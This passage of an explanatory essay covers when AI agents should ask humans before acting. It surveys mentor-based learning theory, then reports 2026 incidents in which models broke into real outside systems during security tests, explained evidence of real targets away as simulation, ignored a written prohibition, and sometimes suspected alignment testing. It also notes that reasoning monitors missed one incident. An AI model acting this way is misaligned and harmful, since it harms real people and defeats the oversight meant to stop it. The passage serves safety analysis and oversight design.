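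They first prove that this is impossible in general. An opponent can divide the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no answer in most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it completely.

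The guarantee also requires that the mentor's action in one situation be nearly as good in similar situations, and that the mentor follow a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Because this second rule is based on unfamiliarity, the algorithm doesn't need to estimate how bad a mistake would be.

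If n numbers describe a situation, then over T steps the extra risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that takes a million steps with n = 1 asks about 100,000 questions and has an extra risk of about 1 percent. With n = 10, it asks about 720,000 and the extra risk is about 50 percent. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but this could take impractically long for anything as complicated as an office computer.

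The guarantee is also only relative to the agent's mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may become just as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest not using AI in high-stakes work when nobody can provide a nearly safe mentor. They also assume that the mentor answers every question and never tires.

They left open whether an agent could earn a high reward while avoiding disaster when its actions permanently change what it can do later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can. In MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, both the agent's total loss and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent must again be able to transfer what it learns between similar states.

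### Three kinds of failure in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how real agents behave when nobody is there to approve their actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours without intervening human turns. The models failed in different ways in the three cases that Anthropic analysed in depth.

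Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model had therefore failed to check whether the attack was authorised, which could have changed its action.

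An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. This checking was of little use because the model misread what it saw. It concluded that it was looking at a complete replica, although most of the evidence pointed the other way. It stopped when it noticed the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

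The fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, has had only a preliminary review. That model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The off-switch game always lets the agent switch itself off, but this model apparently had no working equivalent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July 2026, when it deliberately gave models internet access during its own tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) found that the worst case, an attempted attack on a software maintainer, did no real-world harm but was still serious.

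The institute then tested what information would have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. They also questioned the model directly, separately from the task. With about four statements added, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run.

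Learning that the target is real has no value for an agent that behaves like this, because it takes the same action either way. Asking a person whether the target was real wouldn't have helped, but a veto might have. The results fit an agent that gives too little weight to harm. They also fit one that explains the evidence away while it is working, and Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. When they asked models whether the target was real, all the clearly invalid arguments they found were for it being simulated, and Mythos 5 produced the most. They suspect a bias towards completing the assigned task, but lacked the training details that could confirm it.

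Adding a direct prohibition worked better than giving facts alone. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A user's instruction might have had more effect, since the prohibition appeared only in the model's notes about its own work.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where their answer to a direct question was that attacking would cause real harm. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in at most 1 percent.

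Simulations make these rates hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets. The newer Claude models attacked less but also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

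The incidents show that a model's ability to describe a harm correctly is weak evidence that it will ask before causing it. They don't refute the off-switch game, because its assumptions didn't hold. No person was waiting to approve or refuse, and at least one model didn't act as if it shared the interests of the people it affected.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case decisions?

A developer can require an agent to get confirmation before every irreversible action, or let it work out each time whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 merges a day, each of which earns 10 or loses 50. Five carry the 10 percent risk from before, and in the other 95 the chance of harm is 0.1 percent. A perfect review is worth 5 for each risky merge and 0.05 for each of the others. Each request takes up 0.2 of the reviewer's time. The net gain per day, compared with never asking, is

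always ask: 5 × 5 + 95 × 0.05 − 100 × 0.2 = 9.75

ask about the risky merges only: 5 × 5 − 5 × 0.2 = 24

So calculation beats the rule if the agent can tell which merges are risky. If it wrongly believes that each of the 100 merges has a 0.1 percent chance of harm, it never asks, gains nothing, and does worse than the rule by 9.75. The rule protects against errors in the agent's estimates, and after the incidents of 2026 that protection seems worthwhile.

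But the rule can cause approval fatigue. A person who receives 100 requests a day, nearly all harmless, may start approving them without reading. In this example, the rule becomes worse than never asking once the reviewer misses about a third of the harmful merges. A reviewer who approves everything provides no protection, and the agent still waits for every answer. People also abandon such rules when they can, as experienced Claude Code users do when they stop approving each step.

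A narrower rule keeps much of the protection with fewer requests. For example, the shop could require confirmation only for merges of accounts with different surnames and leave the rest to the agent's judgement. It helps if the rule refers to something that a program outside the model can test. Such a program can enforce "Ask before contacting any address that is not on this list" whatever the model believes, whereas "Ask before touching a real outside system" would not have stopped a model that had persuaded itself that the system was simulated.

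The reviewer also needs to see the action itself, not only the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the main Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A tired human reviewer could easily make the same mistake. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors can block an action as it happens, and they caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests.

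Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves the decision to pause largely to the model's judgement. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for a person, such as asking a question while it continues to work or making its choices easy to reverse. It should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This is an informal version of the value-of-information calculation, and it depends on the model recognising that an action is destructive.

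The constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. In the off-switch game, an agent stops deferring when it is confident, so this commitment covers the case where uncertainty no longer gives the agent a reason to defer. But a written commitment only has an effect if the model still follows it after training and throughout long tasks, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit prohibition in its own notes. For the few actions that nobody could undo, it is safer to withhold the means of taking them until a person has approved.
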